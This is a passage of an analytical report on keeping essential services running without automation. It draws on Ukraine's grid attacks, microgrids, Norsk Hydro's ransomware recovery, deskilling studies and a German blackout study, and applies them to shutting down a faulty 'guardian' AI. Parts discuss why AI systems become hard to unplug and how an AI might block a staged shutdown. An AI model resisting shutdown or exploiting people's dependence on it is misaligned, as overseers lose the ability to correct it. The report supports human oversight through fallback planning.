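Manual work may not scale well. Marty Edwards, then a US official responsible for the security of industrial controls, told E&E News that it is easier in one small region than across several states. If each visit takes an hour including travel, ten crews can restore 50 substations in five hours. For 5,000 substations, the same crews would need about three weeks of work around the clock.

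American specialists disagreed about whether to bring such controls back. Michael Assante and two colleagues wanted more people and non-programmable backups at the most important sites. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called efforts to pursue manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward" and recommended better patches and safer code. His remedies make a break-in less likely but would do little about an AI that already had permission to give commands. Manual controls are a more useful precaution against that.

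### Missiles and drones since 2022

The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) puts Ukraine's available generating capacity at about 38 gigawatts (GW) before the invasion. Occupation and attacks removed 19 GW in the first year, and after more strikes in spring 2024 only 12 GW remained. The government expected repairs and new plants to raise the total to 17.6 GW for the winter of 2025–26. But by mid-January 2026, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, the country had about 11 GW to meet demand of 18 GW.

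*Holding the Grid* (2026), by the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, describes many attacks after which power stations could still produce electricity but damaged substations and lines could not deliver it. On 23 November 2022, strikes of this kind caused a near-total national blackout. A generator beside a hospital can keep supplying it after such an attack because the power does not have to travel through those substations and lines.

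Households went without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, more than a fifth of the year. In January 2026 some areas, including Kyiv, lost it for 17 hours a day or more. The shortage also disrupted other services. After an attack on 20 January, all three districts on Kyiv's left bank lost their water supply. DiXi Group cites evidence that pipes then froze and burst in some buildings, though the number is unconfirmed. Those buildings needed pipe repairs as well as electricity before water or heat could return. The time available for a restart can therefore be much shorter in winter.

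The national grid did not collapse that winter (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026, *Lessons from last winter*), but the attacks have resumed. On 13 October 2026, strikes seriously damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power (Global Rift, 2026, *The War on the Grid*). Two days later, the head of Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, advised businesses and households to get their own power sources. By November, repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairs (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*). The engineers who restarted the Spanish and Portuguese grids did not face repeated damage, because the cause of their blackout had gone by the time they began.

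### Small generators for hospitals, waterworks and towns

Ukraine has responded by putting many small power plants close to the people who need them. Many are cogeneration units, engines that usually burn gas and supply heat as well as electricity. *Ukraine's energy defence* (Valova, 2025) describes them as forming "energy islands" for hospitals, water utilities and district heating.

The figures below come from the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026), the two IEA reports, Kyrychenko's *Ukraine set to roll out 500 MW in decentralised power generation* (2026), and Ukrinform's *Over 29,000 generators already installed at municipal enterprises across Ukraine*. The categories overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

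| Equipment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Small gas-fired plants, July 2026 | About 1,800 MW installed, and another 532 MW under construction |
| Local generation for municipal services, January 2026 | More than 570 MW, almost all of it paid for with foreign aid |
| Backup generators at municipal enterprises | More than 29,000 |
| Large batteries, September 2025 | 200 MW across six sites, enough to supply 600,000 homes for two hours |
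| Solar panels at hospitals | 83 hospitals |

In Khmelnytskyi, gas engines at the city's large boiler houses keep the pumps running, according to Komersant's *Distributed energy generation*. In the Vinnytsia region, the local utility and a small hydropower company created five microgrids that can supply nearby settlements during a complete blackout. Kharkiv is close to the front line, but it had installed heat pumps, cogeneration units and mobile boilers. According to the IEA, it was better prepared in January 2026 than Kyiv, where more than 5,500 residential buildings had no heating.

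The IEA reports that attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralised generating capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity. Small plants are harder to find and quicker to replace. But part of the difference is probably due to Russia's choice of targets, since a large power station is a better use of a missile. If Ukraine came to depend mainly on small plants, Russia would have more reason to attack them. The comparison also applies only to physical attacks, because a bad software update, unlike a missile, can reach a thousand small plants as easily as one.

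### How a microgrid works

A generator and some solar panels do not make a microgrid unless they can run together as an island. Islanding involves five steps:

1. **Detecting that the grid has failed.** A controller watches for voltage or frequency outside the normal range. If local generation happens to match local demand, both may look normal for a while, so many devices also push the frequency slightly off course. A live grid resists the push, and a dead one does not.
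2. **Disconnecting.** A switch separates the microgrid from the public network. Otherwise it would try to supply the whole neighbourhood and could electrocute people repairing the lines.
3. **Setting its own frequency.** At least one source must create a steady alternating current for the others to follow. An engine can do this. Solar panels and batteries need an inverter, a device that converts their direct current into alternating current. Most home solar inverters can only follow an existing supply, so they shut down in a blackout even in full sunshine. A "grid-forming" inverter can create the supply itself.
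4. **Sharing the load.** The sources must produce exactly as much as customers use, and none should be overloaded.
5. **Reconnecting.** When the grid returns, the controller synchronises with it before closing the switch, as operators do when they join two islands during a national restart.

Sharing the load would be easy with a central controller, but then everything would depend on that controller. Generators can manage without one by using droop control, in which each lets the frequency fall slightly as its output rises:

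f = f₀ − mP.

Here f is the frequency in hertz (cycles per second), f₀ is the frequency at zero output, P is the generator's output, and m determines how steeply the frequency falls.

Suppose that generator A can produce 100 kilowatts (kW) and generator B 50 kW. Their owner sets both to run at 51 hertz with no load and 50 hertz at full load, so m is 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B. Generators on the same network settle at the same frequency, which means that

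0.01 × P(A) = 0.02 × P(B).

A therefore always supplies twice as much as B. If customers use 90 kW, A supplies 60 kW and B supplies 30 kW, and the frequency is 51 − 0.6 = 50.4 hertz. When somebody switches on a 30 kW pump, both generators slow down a little and increase their output until A supplies 80 kW and B supplies 40 kW, at 50.2 hertz. The generators need no data link because each can measure the frequency locally.

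If B breaks down while customers are using 90 kW, A takes over the whole load and the frequency settles at 50.1 hertz. If they are using 120 kW, A cannot supply it all and the frequency drops below 50. A simple relay can then disconnect less important customers until the rest need no more than 100 kW.

Many microgrids add a central controller that brings the frequency back to exactly 50 hertz and chooses the cheapest mix of sources. If the controller stops, droop control keeps the power on at a slightly different frequency and a higher cost. An AI could safely take the controller's role if it could not change the droop settings or open the switches. The IEA says that platforms with AI-assisted decisions became essential for coordinating Ukraine's many small sources. Relying on these platforms need not be dangerous if the sources can still share the load when the platform is down, which owners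 can test by switching it off.

### Fuel, spare parts and cost

Small gas plants all need gas, even if they are far apart. The attacks of early October 2025 stopped almost 60% of Ukraine's gas production, and the country had to import more. Debt could also interrupt the supply. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in April that heating utilities owed the state gas company more than 100 billion hryvnias ($2.3 billion), and that a former head of the gas pipeline operator feared the debt might make it impossible to buy gas for the next winter.

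Diesel generators don't depend on the gas network, but they need fuel deliveries. A 100 kW generator burns roughly 650 litres a day at full load, so a 2,000-litre tank lasts about three days. DiXi Group reports that output can fall to 70% of the rated level at −10 °C, and that diesel fuel can turn to gel in extreme cold. Food shops in Kyiv ran generators around the clock that were designed to run for 8–12 hours at a time. Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but they produce the least power in winter, when Ukraine needs it most.

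DiXi Group finds that recovery has depended more on standard equipment than on the amount of funding, because crews can fit a standard part in days when a special one might take weeks. But sites that use the same equipment also share its flaws. Utilities can get most of the benefit of quick repairs and still limit shared flaws by standardising simple parts such as cables, connectors and transformers while buying controllers and their software from several makers.

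Independence also costs more, because each island needs its own reserve. Suppose ten towns each need 10 MW and buy 5 MW generators. A town on its own needs three generators to survive the loss of one, so the ten towns need 30 in total. If they shared a network, 22 would cover the loss of any two. Connecting the towns is therefore the cheapest arrangement for ordinary days. To combine lower cost with some independence, a country can connect the towns but give each enough generation to run its hospital and waterworks if the connection fails.

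Ukraine's small gas plants are still far from replacing the grid. Their 1.8 GW of capacity is about a tenth of peak winter demand, and not all of it would be available in a blackout. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, 1.1 GW of the 1.4 GW in service in February 2026 fed the public grid, and only 0.3 GW served the owners' own needs. A plant that feeds the grid can keep supplying its neighbours in a blackout only if the local network can run separately from the rest of the grid.

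In Kyiv, 136 backup generators, 15 cogeneration units and 69 mobile boilers kept the heating system broadly working, but they could not make up for strikes on three large plants that provided 47% of the city's heating capacity. Helme (2026), in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system*, reports that regional plans for the coming winter were only 47% complete in September. Бондаренко (2026), in *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет*, reports that a former head of Ukrenergo has called the programme of new generation a failure in practice. That judgement is fair if the aim was to replace lost power stations, but the small plants have clearly helped to keep pumps and operating theatres running, which takes much less power.

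### Inverters that depend on their maker

Households own the largest number of Ukraine's small installations, mostly solar systems of 5–30 kW, according to *Ukraine's Energy Sector in 2025* (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026). Each solar system needs an inverter, and many inverters connect to their maker's servers for monitoring and updates. The maker, or anyone who breaks into its systems, might be able to use this connection to switch off equipment in thousands of homes.

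In November 2024, owners in the United States reported that inverters made by the Chinese company Deye had stopped working and displayed an error message. BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* attributes the shutdowns to Deye and says that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye's hardware under its own name, said it had no control over Deye's actions. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, described reports of "unauthorized disabling" and said some messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests a dispute over who could sell the inverters in which country.

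Deye denied this, telling heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. The accounts are consistent that inverters displayed a message, but they leave unclear how many stopped or whether anyone sent a command. An automatic check in the software could have disabled them without a command. The difference would hardly matter to a hospital that relied on such an inverter, because either way the maker's software could stop a working machine that the hospital owned.

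Less disputed cases also show the weakness. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that an automatic Deye update left some small solar systems unable to supply electricity, and that it installed itself even where owners had tried to prevent this by blocking an internet address. In April 2026, pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* described a flaw in inverters from another maker, AP Systems, that could let an attacker shut down many of them at once. The specialist who found the flaw estimated that breaking in took an hour with AI and would have taken three days without it.

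Owners can reduce the risk by choosing inverters that run indefinitely without a connection and install updates only with the owner's approval. Those owners would then have to install security patches themselves, and many would forget. A hospital might do better with an inverter that sends data out but accepts changes only from somebody on site.

### When a thousand microgrids count as one

A thousand microgrids count as one system for a given hazard if a single event can stop most of them before people can repair them. Ukraine's small plants are separate systems when the hazard is a missile attack, but many of them are one system when the hazard is the loss of the national gas supply.

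Suppose that each of a thousand microgrids has a 1% chance of failing when the main grid goes down. If the failures are independent, about ten microgrids will fail, and more than 30 failures would be extremely unlikely. If they all run the same software and the 1% is the chance of a flaw in it, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all will. The average is ten in both cases, so a planner who looked only at average reliability would see no difference. In the beta-factor model, β would be close to 1 in the second case.

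Disconnecting the microgrids from the internet removes the danger of a bad update or a hostile command, but they could still all fail together. In a national blackout, they all run their islanding software at the same moment, so a flaw in it that had stayed hidden for years could appear in every microgrid just when people needed the power. Owners can look for such flaws by disconnecting a few microgrids from the grid at different times, while the grid can still take over if they fail.

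If four makers each supply 250 microgrids, and each maker's software has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of losing at least 250 microgrids rises from 1% with a single maker to nearly 4%, but the chance of losing all 1,000 falls from 1% to one in 100 million. The real chance of losing them all would be higher, because makers may buy the same chips or copy the same open-source code, and separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases. A country that could manage with three quarters of its microgrids would still gain a great deal from using several makers.

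A guardian AI could undo that gain. If it could send commands to every microgrid, it could disrupt all of them at once by acting wrongly, even if different makers had built them.

Repair time also matters. If each microgrid had a switch that let staff bypass the software and run an engine by hand, 100 crews could restore all thousand in 20 hours at two hours a visit. Trained staff already on site could do it in minutes. Without the switch, operators would have to wait for the maker to find the flaw and send a fix, possibly over a network that had also lost power.

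## Norsk Hydro's return to manual work, and the cost of switching an AI off

A switch that bypasses the software is useful only if somebody knows how to run the machine by hand. On 19 March 2019 criminals encrypted the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees in 40 countries, and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay and kept most of its production going with manual work. No AI was involved, but Hydro's managers had to shut down a network that the whole company used because they could no longer trust it, and the owners of a faulty AI guardian might have to do the same.

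### Which plants could work without computers

The attackers had got in three months earlier, through an infected email attachment from a trusted customer. They obtained administrators' credentials and spread the ransomware from Hydro's own servers (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Hydro's IT staff shut down the network before they fully understood what was attacking it. By then the ransomware had reached 22,000 computers at 170 sites, according to the BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m*.

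Hydro's power stations ran normally because Norwegian rules require their systems to be separate from the company's IT platform, as the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* explains. The smelters kept up normal output with more manual work. Most of the disruption was in Extruded Solutions, which pushes heated aluminium through shaped openings to make parts such as window frames. On the first day, several of its plants stopped because they could not connect to their production systems, according to Norsk Hydro's *Hydro subject to cyber attack* (2019).

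The company's later bulletins, including *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019), *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) and *Update on cyber attack April 12* (2019), show how quickly the division recovered:

| Date | Output of Extruded Solutions, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 21 March | About 50% |
| 26 March | 70–80%, but almost nothing from its Building Systems unit |
| 28 March | 80–85%, with Building Systems at 40–50% |
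| 12 April | 85–90%, measured by value |

A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but an extrusion plant makes parts to order and needs records of who ordered what. Most of Hydro's factory machines did not depend directly on the company's IT platform, but they could not run for long without customer lists and order books. A competitor told the trade publication Argus that Hydro was still producing metal by hand in Europe but could not ship it because it lacked customers' order numbers and addresses.

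One Belgian plant worked almost normally because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, printed out all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder. Staff elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for printouts.

Hydro also ran short of manual skills. Halvor Molland, its head of communications, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some machines had been automated for so long that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired workers came back to help, though Molland did not go as far as headlines that said they had saved the company. He thought Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and should put some manual controls back. Manual work was not always enough, even with the retirees, and the BBC reports that in many cases production lines had to stop.

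Most of the company went without its usual computers for six to eight weeks, and after three months full recovery was still many months away. The total cost was about 800 million kroner, according to Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*. Norsk Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) put the cost up to the end of March at 400–450 million. About half of the total cost therefore came in the first 13 days, which suggests that preparing for the first days of an outage is especially worthwhile.

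Hydro's experience suggests that manual fallback can work, but a joint failure would be harder to manage. The company still had electricity and telephones, and it sent employees instructions by text message and WhatsApp. It could rebuild its systems from backups that the attackers had not reached. Some customers received aluminium from stock and others could wait, but a town cannot wait two weeks for half of its water.

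The number of retirees is also limited. Norsk Hydro could call on them because other companies did not need them that week. If every factory and waterworks in a country lost its automation at once, there would be far too few retirees who could run the plants by hand, and a few decades after the last manual plant closed there would be none.

### Why people might leave a dangerous guardian running

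Hydro could shut down its network within hours partly because its power stations and smelters could run without it. If a guardian AI ran essential services that had no fallback, people might hesitate to switch it off even with good reason to think it was acting wrongly.

Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials asked that question about dangerous AI. Sourbut lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug. It may become powerful too quickly for anyone to react, or people may not notice its power or its harmful aims. It may have no single point of failure. Other valuable things may depend on it. It may be able to defend itself, or it may copy itself or expand. Any one of these properties can be sufficient if the system has enough of it.

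Dependence is the property a guardian could acquire most innocently, since it requires no resistance from the AI. Sourbut points out that it obstructs a shutdown both because the shutdown does collateral damage and because the people who would suffer that damage have a reason to oppose it. Countries might therefore disagree about whether to switch off a worldwide guardian. A country whose waterworks could run by hand might vote to do so at the first sign of trouble, while a country without that fallback would be voting to cut off its own water.

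Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that an organisation may keep the legal authority to stop an AI and physical access to it, yet be unable to use either because it has no workable alternative. For them, the important question is whether people could take a job back from the AI in practice. People could lose that ability gradually, as staff with the right knowledge left, without anyone deciding to give it up.

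A fallback, like full storage tanks at a waterworks, would let people stop the AI on weaker evidence. Suppose officials are unsure whether a guardian is faulty, and a faulty one would do 1,000 units of harm if it kept running. Switching it off would do 300 units of harm if services stopped too, but only 30 if staff could run them by hand. (All three figures are invented, and they include the harm from losing the guardian's protection.) To minimise the average harm, officials without a fallback should switch the guardian off only if they are more than 30% sure that it is faulty. With a fallback, that threshold would fall to 3%, and a false alarm would do a tenth as much harm.

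### Partial, staged and rehearsed shutdowns

People can switch off a guardian without switching off everything at once. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a shutdown plan should settle in advance what needs to stop, who can authorise it, how other systems will respond and which functions must continue by other means. They also note that people do not need to understand a fault fully before acting on warning signs. Hydro's staff acted before they fully understood what was wrong.

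In a partial shutdown, the guardian would lose control of pumps and power lines but would continue to watch for threats and give warnings. That would be enough if the fault were only in how it ran services, but not if the fault were in its judgement.

In a staged shutdown, regions would move to manual work one at a time while the rest stayed connected. Specialists could help each region through its first days and then move on. If each region took three days, a country with ten regions would need a month. That pace would be sensible for retiring a guardian that was ageing or slowly getting worse, but much too slow if the guardian was poisoning the water. People would then need a way to cut all its control links at once, and services that could run on fixed settings while staff took over.

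A staged shutdown also assumes that the guardian will not use the month to prevent the remaining stages. Sourbut mentions the well-known argument that an AI can often do its job better if it stops people from switching it off, but sets it aside as a separate question from dependence. Manual fallback removes one reason for people not to attempt a shutdown, but it does not make an AI any more willing to accept one.

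### Do skills fade when machines do the work?

Every version of the plan relies on people who can still do the work. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automated plants tend to lose such people. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and they lose skills they don't use. When the machine fails, the operator also needs time to work out what the process is doing. The situation is likely to be unusual, so it requires more skill than normal operation.

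Bainbridge also observed that the automated plants of that time relied on operators who had learned their skills by hand, and predicted that later generations would lack those skills. Hydro's machines with no qualified operators fit that prediction. Another of the ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared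 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

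The study did not assign doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) says the study probably did not account for every difference between the two groups of patients. Zhou also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

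The results with the AI switched on are a further reason for caution. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than before the AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had made less careful. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) per examination hardly changed.

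Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. Whether operators had lost skill or focus would matter for a guardian, because unfocused operators might recover within days, while those who had forgotten how to start a pump would need retraining.

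A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
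|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on their attention was continuing, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and the effect may have worn off. The trial has weaknesses. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and the practice they gained over two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

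Other research on doctors is limited. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

The problem may also be worse for essential services than for colonoscopy, because the doctors still did the whole examination themselves and the AI only pointed things out. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a closer parallel. A group of accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

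People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, also described by Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The trial measured learning from only one task, but its result is consistent with Hydro's experience. A utility that still had its older staff could refresh their skills, but one that had hired only people trained on the AI would have to teach them from the beginning.

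### Proving that a plant can run without its AI

A utility can find out whether its staff could cope without its AI by switching the AI off. A 2026 proposal would have chemical plants prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with the staff they have that week. Chemical plants are a reasonable place to start because an AI has run part of one in Japan for 35 days, and because plants generally have safety systems, independent of the AI, that shut equipment down if pressure or temperature goes too high.

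Under the proposal, each plant would write down what should trigger a switch to manual work. Triggers would include faulty sensor data, unstable behaviour after the AI changes a setting, and an operator's sense that something is wrong. Control room operators could then remove the AI from control without waiting for permission. The shift supervisor would decide how long it stayed off. Security staff would investigate but could not veto the decision.

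To pass, a plant would have to reach a stable state quickly, perhaps within 30 minutes, and stay within agreed limits on safety and quality for the whole 72 hours. It would record its error rate without AI and the share of staff who had taken part in a drill. The AI would return as an adviser at first, while people continued to run the plant and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

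Hydro's experience suggests a stricter test. Metal sitting in its yard was no use to customers, so a drill should check that the product reaches people as well as that the machines run. Staff should also have to work without the office computers that hold orders, maintenance records and telephone numbers. Hydro had rehearsed for a cyberattack and mobilised quickly, but it had not imagined losing so much at once. A 72-hour test is also short compared with Hydro's six to eight weeks, or the months that some Ukrainian electricity companies spent switching by hand.

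The proposal does not set an interval between drills, but staff turnover offers one way to choose it. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, about 10% of those on duty at each annual drill will have missed the previous one, compared with 27% if drills are three years apart. A 72-hour drill covers six 12-hour shifts, enough for each of four crews to take at least one turn. For skills that operators need immediately, Bainbridge suggested much more frequent practice, with a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, regular simulator sessions.

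### What drills cost

Suppose that an annual drill lowers a plant's output by 10% for three days, so that it costs 0.3 days of production a year. Without practice, a failure of the AI would stop the plant for 14 days, and with practice for two. If the AI fails once in 20 years, drills save an average of 0.6 days a year, twice what they cost. If it fails once a century they save only 0.12 days, and a company would have good commercial reasons to give them up. (The figures are invented.)

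That calculation includes only the company's own production. Two weeks without water would harm a city far more than it would cost the water company in lost sales, so a regulator would have grounds to require drills the company would not choose to run. The Norwegian rule that kept Hydro's power stations separate shows governments can impose this kind of precaution before anything goes wrong.

During a drill, patients also lose whatever benefit the AI provides. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per hundred when they had AI. If the AI caused that difference, making these doctors practise without it would leave some patients with undetected polyps, unless a more experienced colleague checked. Experienced doctors did no better with AI, so having them practise without it would do patients little harm.

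A badly run drill can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its cooling would keep working after a loss of outside power. Operators had disabled safety systems for the test, and a delay had left it to an unprepared night shift. The proposal for chemical plants would keep the automatic safety systems on throughout. Plants could also start by talking through a failure, which costs almost nothing and might reveal that a junior operator had never run the equipment without AI. They could then practice on a simulator, and on one unit at a time, before trying the whole plant.

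Drills with a guardian could use the same reduced mode as a partial shutdown, so that protection continued during practice. Holding them in one region at a time would let neighbouring regions help if something went wrong. Some drills would have to forbid outside help unless people were in danger, because a real failure could affect those regions too.

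## How long people can manage without services: a German blackout study and global crop models

When a plant loses its automation, staff must get it running by hand before people can no longer live without what it supplies. The most detailed account of the first days of a failure comes from the German parliament's technology assessment office, which studied what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) summarise the study in English in *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*. The full study is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gefährdung und Verletzbarkeit moderner Gesellschaften* (2011). Researchers have also modelled how much food farmers could grow without industry in the following months and years.

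### What the German study assumed

The office was asked only about the consequences of a blackout, but it also checked whether one could last for weeks. It concluded that this would require physical damage to hard-to-replace equipment. In its example, attackers set fire to the main transformers at several power stations at once, and after about a day officials realise that the outage could last for weeks. The Iberian blackout was much milder because the equipment survived. A guardian AI that simply crashed would probably leave the transformers intact too, but one that acted wrongly might destroy them.

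The German scenario is also easier than a joint failure because the rest of Germany and its neighbours still have power and can send fuel, food and soldiers.

The office relied on expert interviews and records of past outages, and did no modelling. It called the study preliminary and parts of it very uncertain. Most of its accounts of individual sectors stop after eight to ten days, because by then the combined failures amount to a catastrophe.

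### The first ten days

| Service | First 24 hours | Rest of the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Most landlines fail at once. Local exchanges and mobile masts follow within 15 minutes to eight hours | Long-distance exchanges and government networks run out of backup power |
| Water | Pumps stop, and the reserves at many waterworks last a few hours at most. Higher districts lose their supply completely | People depend on emergency wells and tankers |
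| Sewage | Most toilets stop flushing, and sewage escapes where pumps have no generator | Toilets clog. Treatment plants that run out of fuel divert sewage into rivers |
| Food shops | Most food factories stop | Shelves empty within a few days, and few warehouses can keep food frozen for more than two |
| Hospitals | Generators keep them partly working, while most pharmacies and doctors' practices close | Drugs, blood and fuel run short, and care breaks down by the end of the week |
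| Fuel | Most filling stations close, because their pumps need electricity | Private traffic dwindles, and generators and emergency vehicles compete for deliveries |

Long-distance telephone exchanges have backup power for between eight hours and four days, but this helps callers little because they connect through local exchanges and masts that may fail within minutes. When a snowstorm cut off the Münsterland region in 2005, 88% of the 591 residents in one survey could not use their landlines and 73% could not use their mobiles. About half of German landlines were still analogue in 2009, and the simplest analogue phones drew their power through the telephone line. Germany has since moved to internet telephony, which needs a powered router in each home, so more phones would now fail immediately. According to APuZ (2024), a German political journal, deaths could rise within hours because people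 could not call an ambulance.

Germany has 5,200 emergency wells that are separate from its normal water system. Jehn's *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, a review of the study, puts their capacity at about 15 litres per person per day, which is enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing. To supply the whole country, each well would have to serve about 16,000 people and deliver 10,000 litres an hour around the clock. People would have to carry the water home or wait for tankers, which need fuel. Fifteen litres is also too little to flush toilets normally. Petermann and colleagues expect a growing risk of disease, although Jehn thinks blocked sewers would take weeks to become a serious problem.

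Shops run out of food and filling stations run out of fuel while large stocks remain elsewhere. Most petrol and diesel is in tanks above ground, so crews could fill tankers by gravity. But without telephones, officials would struggle to learn which hospital or waterworks would run out of fuel next. Warehouses hold a lot of food, most of it frozen. On farms, backup generators usually have fuel for a day. When ventilation fails in a shed of several thousand pigs or chickens, the animals may die within hours.

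Hospitals keep running longer in a blackout than other medical services, so they receive more patients than they can treat. Nursing homes and dialysis centres have to send people to hospitals, which can discharge only patients who can look after themselves. According to APuZ, if the blackout lasted several days, many people in nursing homes would die as medicines ran short, residents got too cold and carers could not get to work.

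Petermann and colleagues expect some people to become aggressive and others to cooperate and help, and they consider common assumptions about mass panic largely questionable. But they think that even if Germany mobilised every organisation and resource it had, it could only lessen the catastrophe.

Outside help may achieve more than that suggests, at least in a shorter blackout. A 2003 power cut affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In Ontario, some mobile phone companies brought in generators from outside the province, and all mobile services were working normally by the fourth day. In a worldwide failure, there would be no unaffected region to supply generators.

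### Insulin

Petermann and colleagues expect insulin to run short in the first week. About nine million people worldwide have type 1 diabetes and make little or no insulin. Without injections, most would become dangerously ill within days and die within days or weeks.

Manufacturers grow modified yeast or bacteria in large tanks, purify the insulin the microbes produce, and seal it in sterile vials or cartridges. Three companies supply most of the world's insulin. In a regional blackout, their factories elsewhere would keep working, and the difficulty would be delivery. A worldwide blackout would also stop production, and restarting it would take electricity, very clean water, chemicals, packaging and laboratories to test each batch.

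Unopened insulin should stay in a refrigerator, but most kinds remain usable for about four weeks at room temperature. This limit is cautious, since tests have found little loss of strength after several months at up to 25 °C. Losing refrigeration is therefore much more dangerous in a hot country than in a German winter.

How long most patients can manage depends on how much insulin they have at home. Suppose each patient collects 30 days' supply at a time, collection dates are spread evenly over the month, and nobody can collect more once the power fails. After a week, 7 ÷ 30, or 23%, of patients would have run out. If they collected 90 days' supply at a time, only 8% would have. If everyone on monthly supplies also kept a spare month at home and used the oldest insulin first, nobody would run out in the first 30 days. Health services would pay for the extra month only once.

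People can also make insulin on a small scale. In Shanghai during the Second World War, Eva Saxl, who had diabetes, and her husband extracted insulin from the pancreases of water buffalo and kept several hundred people alive. They had a laboratory and a medical textbook, and the city still had slaughterhouses. To be able to do the same, a country would need to keep the instructions on paper and know who could follow them.

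### Harvests without industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) modelled how a global failure of electricity grids would affect harvests. The cause might be an extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks, or a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stayed at home. The model covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat.

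The researchers divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 km wide. They estimated how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil, and then took most of those inputs away:

| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial fertiliser | About a tenth of the normal amount, from stocks | None |
| Pesticides | About a tenth of the normal amount, from stocks | None |
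| Fuel for machinery | Enough for normal use | None, so people and cattle do the work |
| Irrigation | Only where it needs no powered pumps | The same |
| Manure | Only from working cattle, because people have eaten most other livestock | The same |

Farmers have enough fuel for the first year only if other users leave it for them. The world's diesel stocks are equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. After that, manure is the only fertiliser left. In the model, there is one working animal for every five hectares, and each produces about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, or 8 kg per hectare. An intensively farmed European wheat field may receive more than 150 kg per hectare.

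| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
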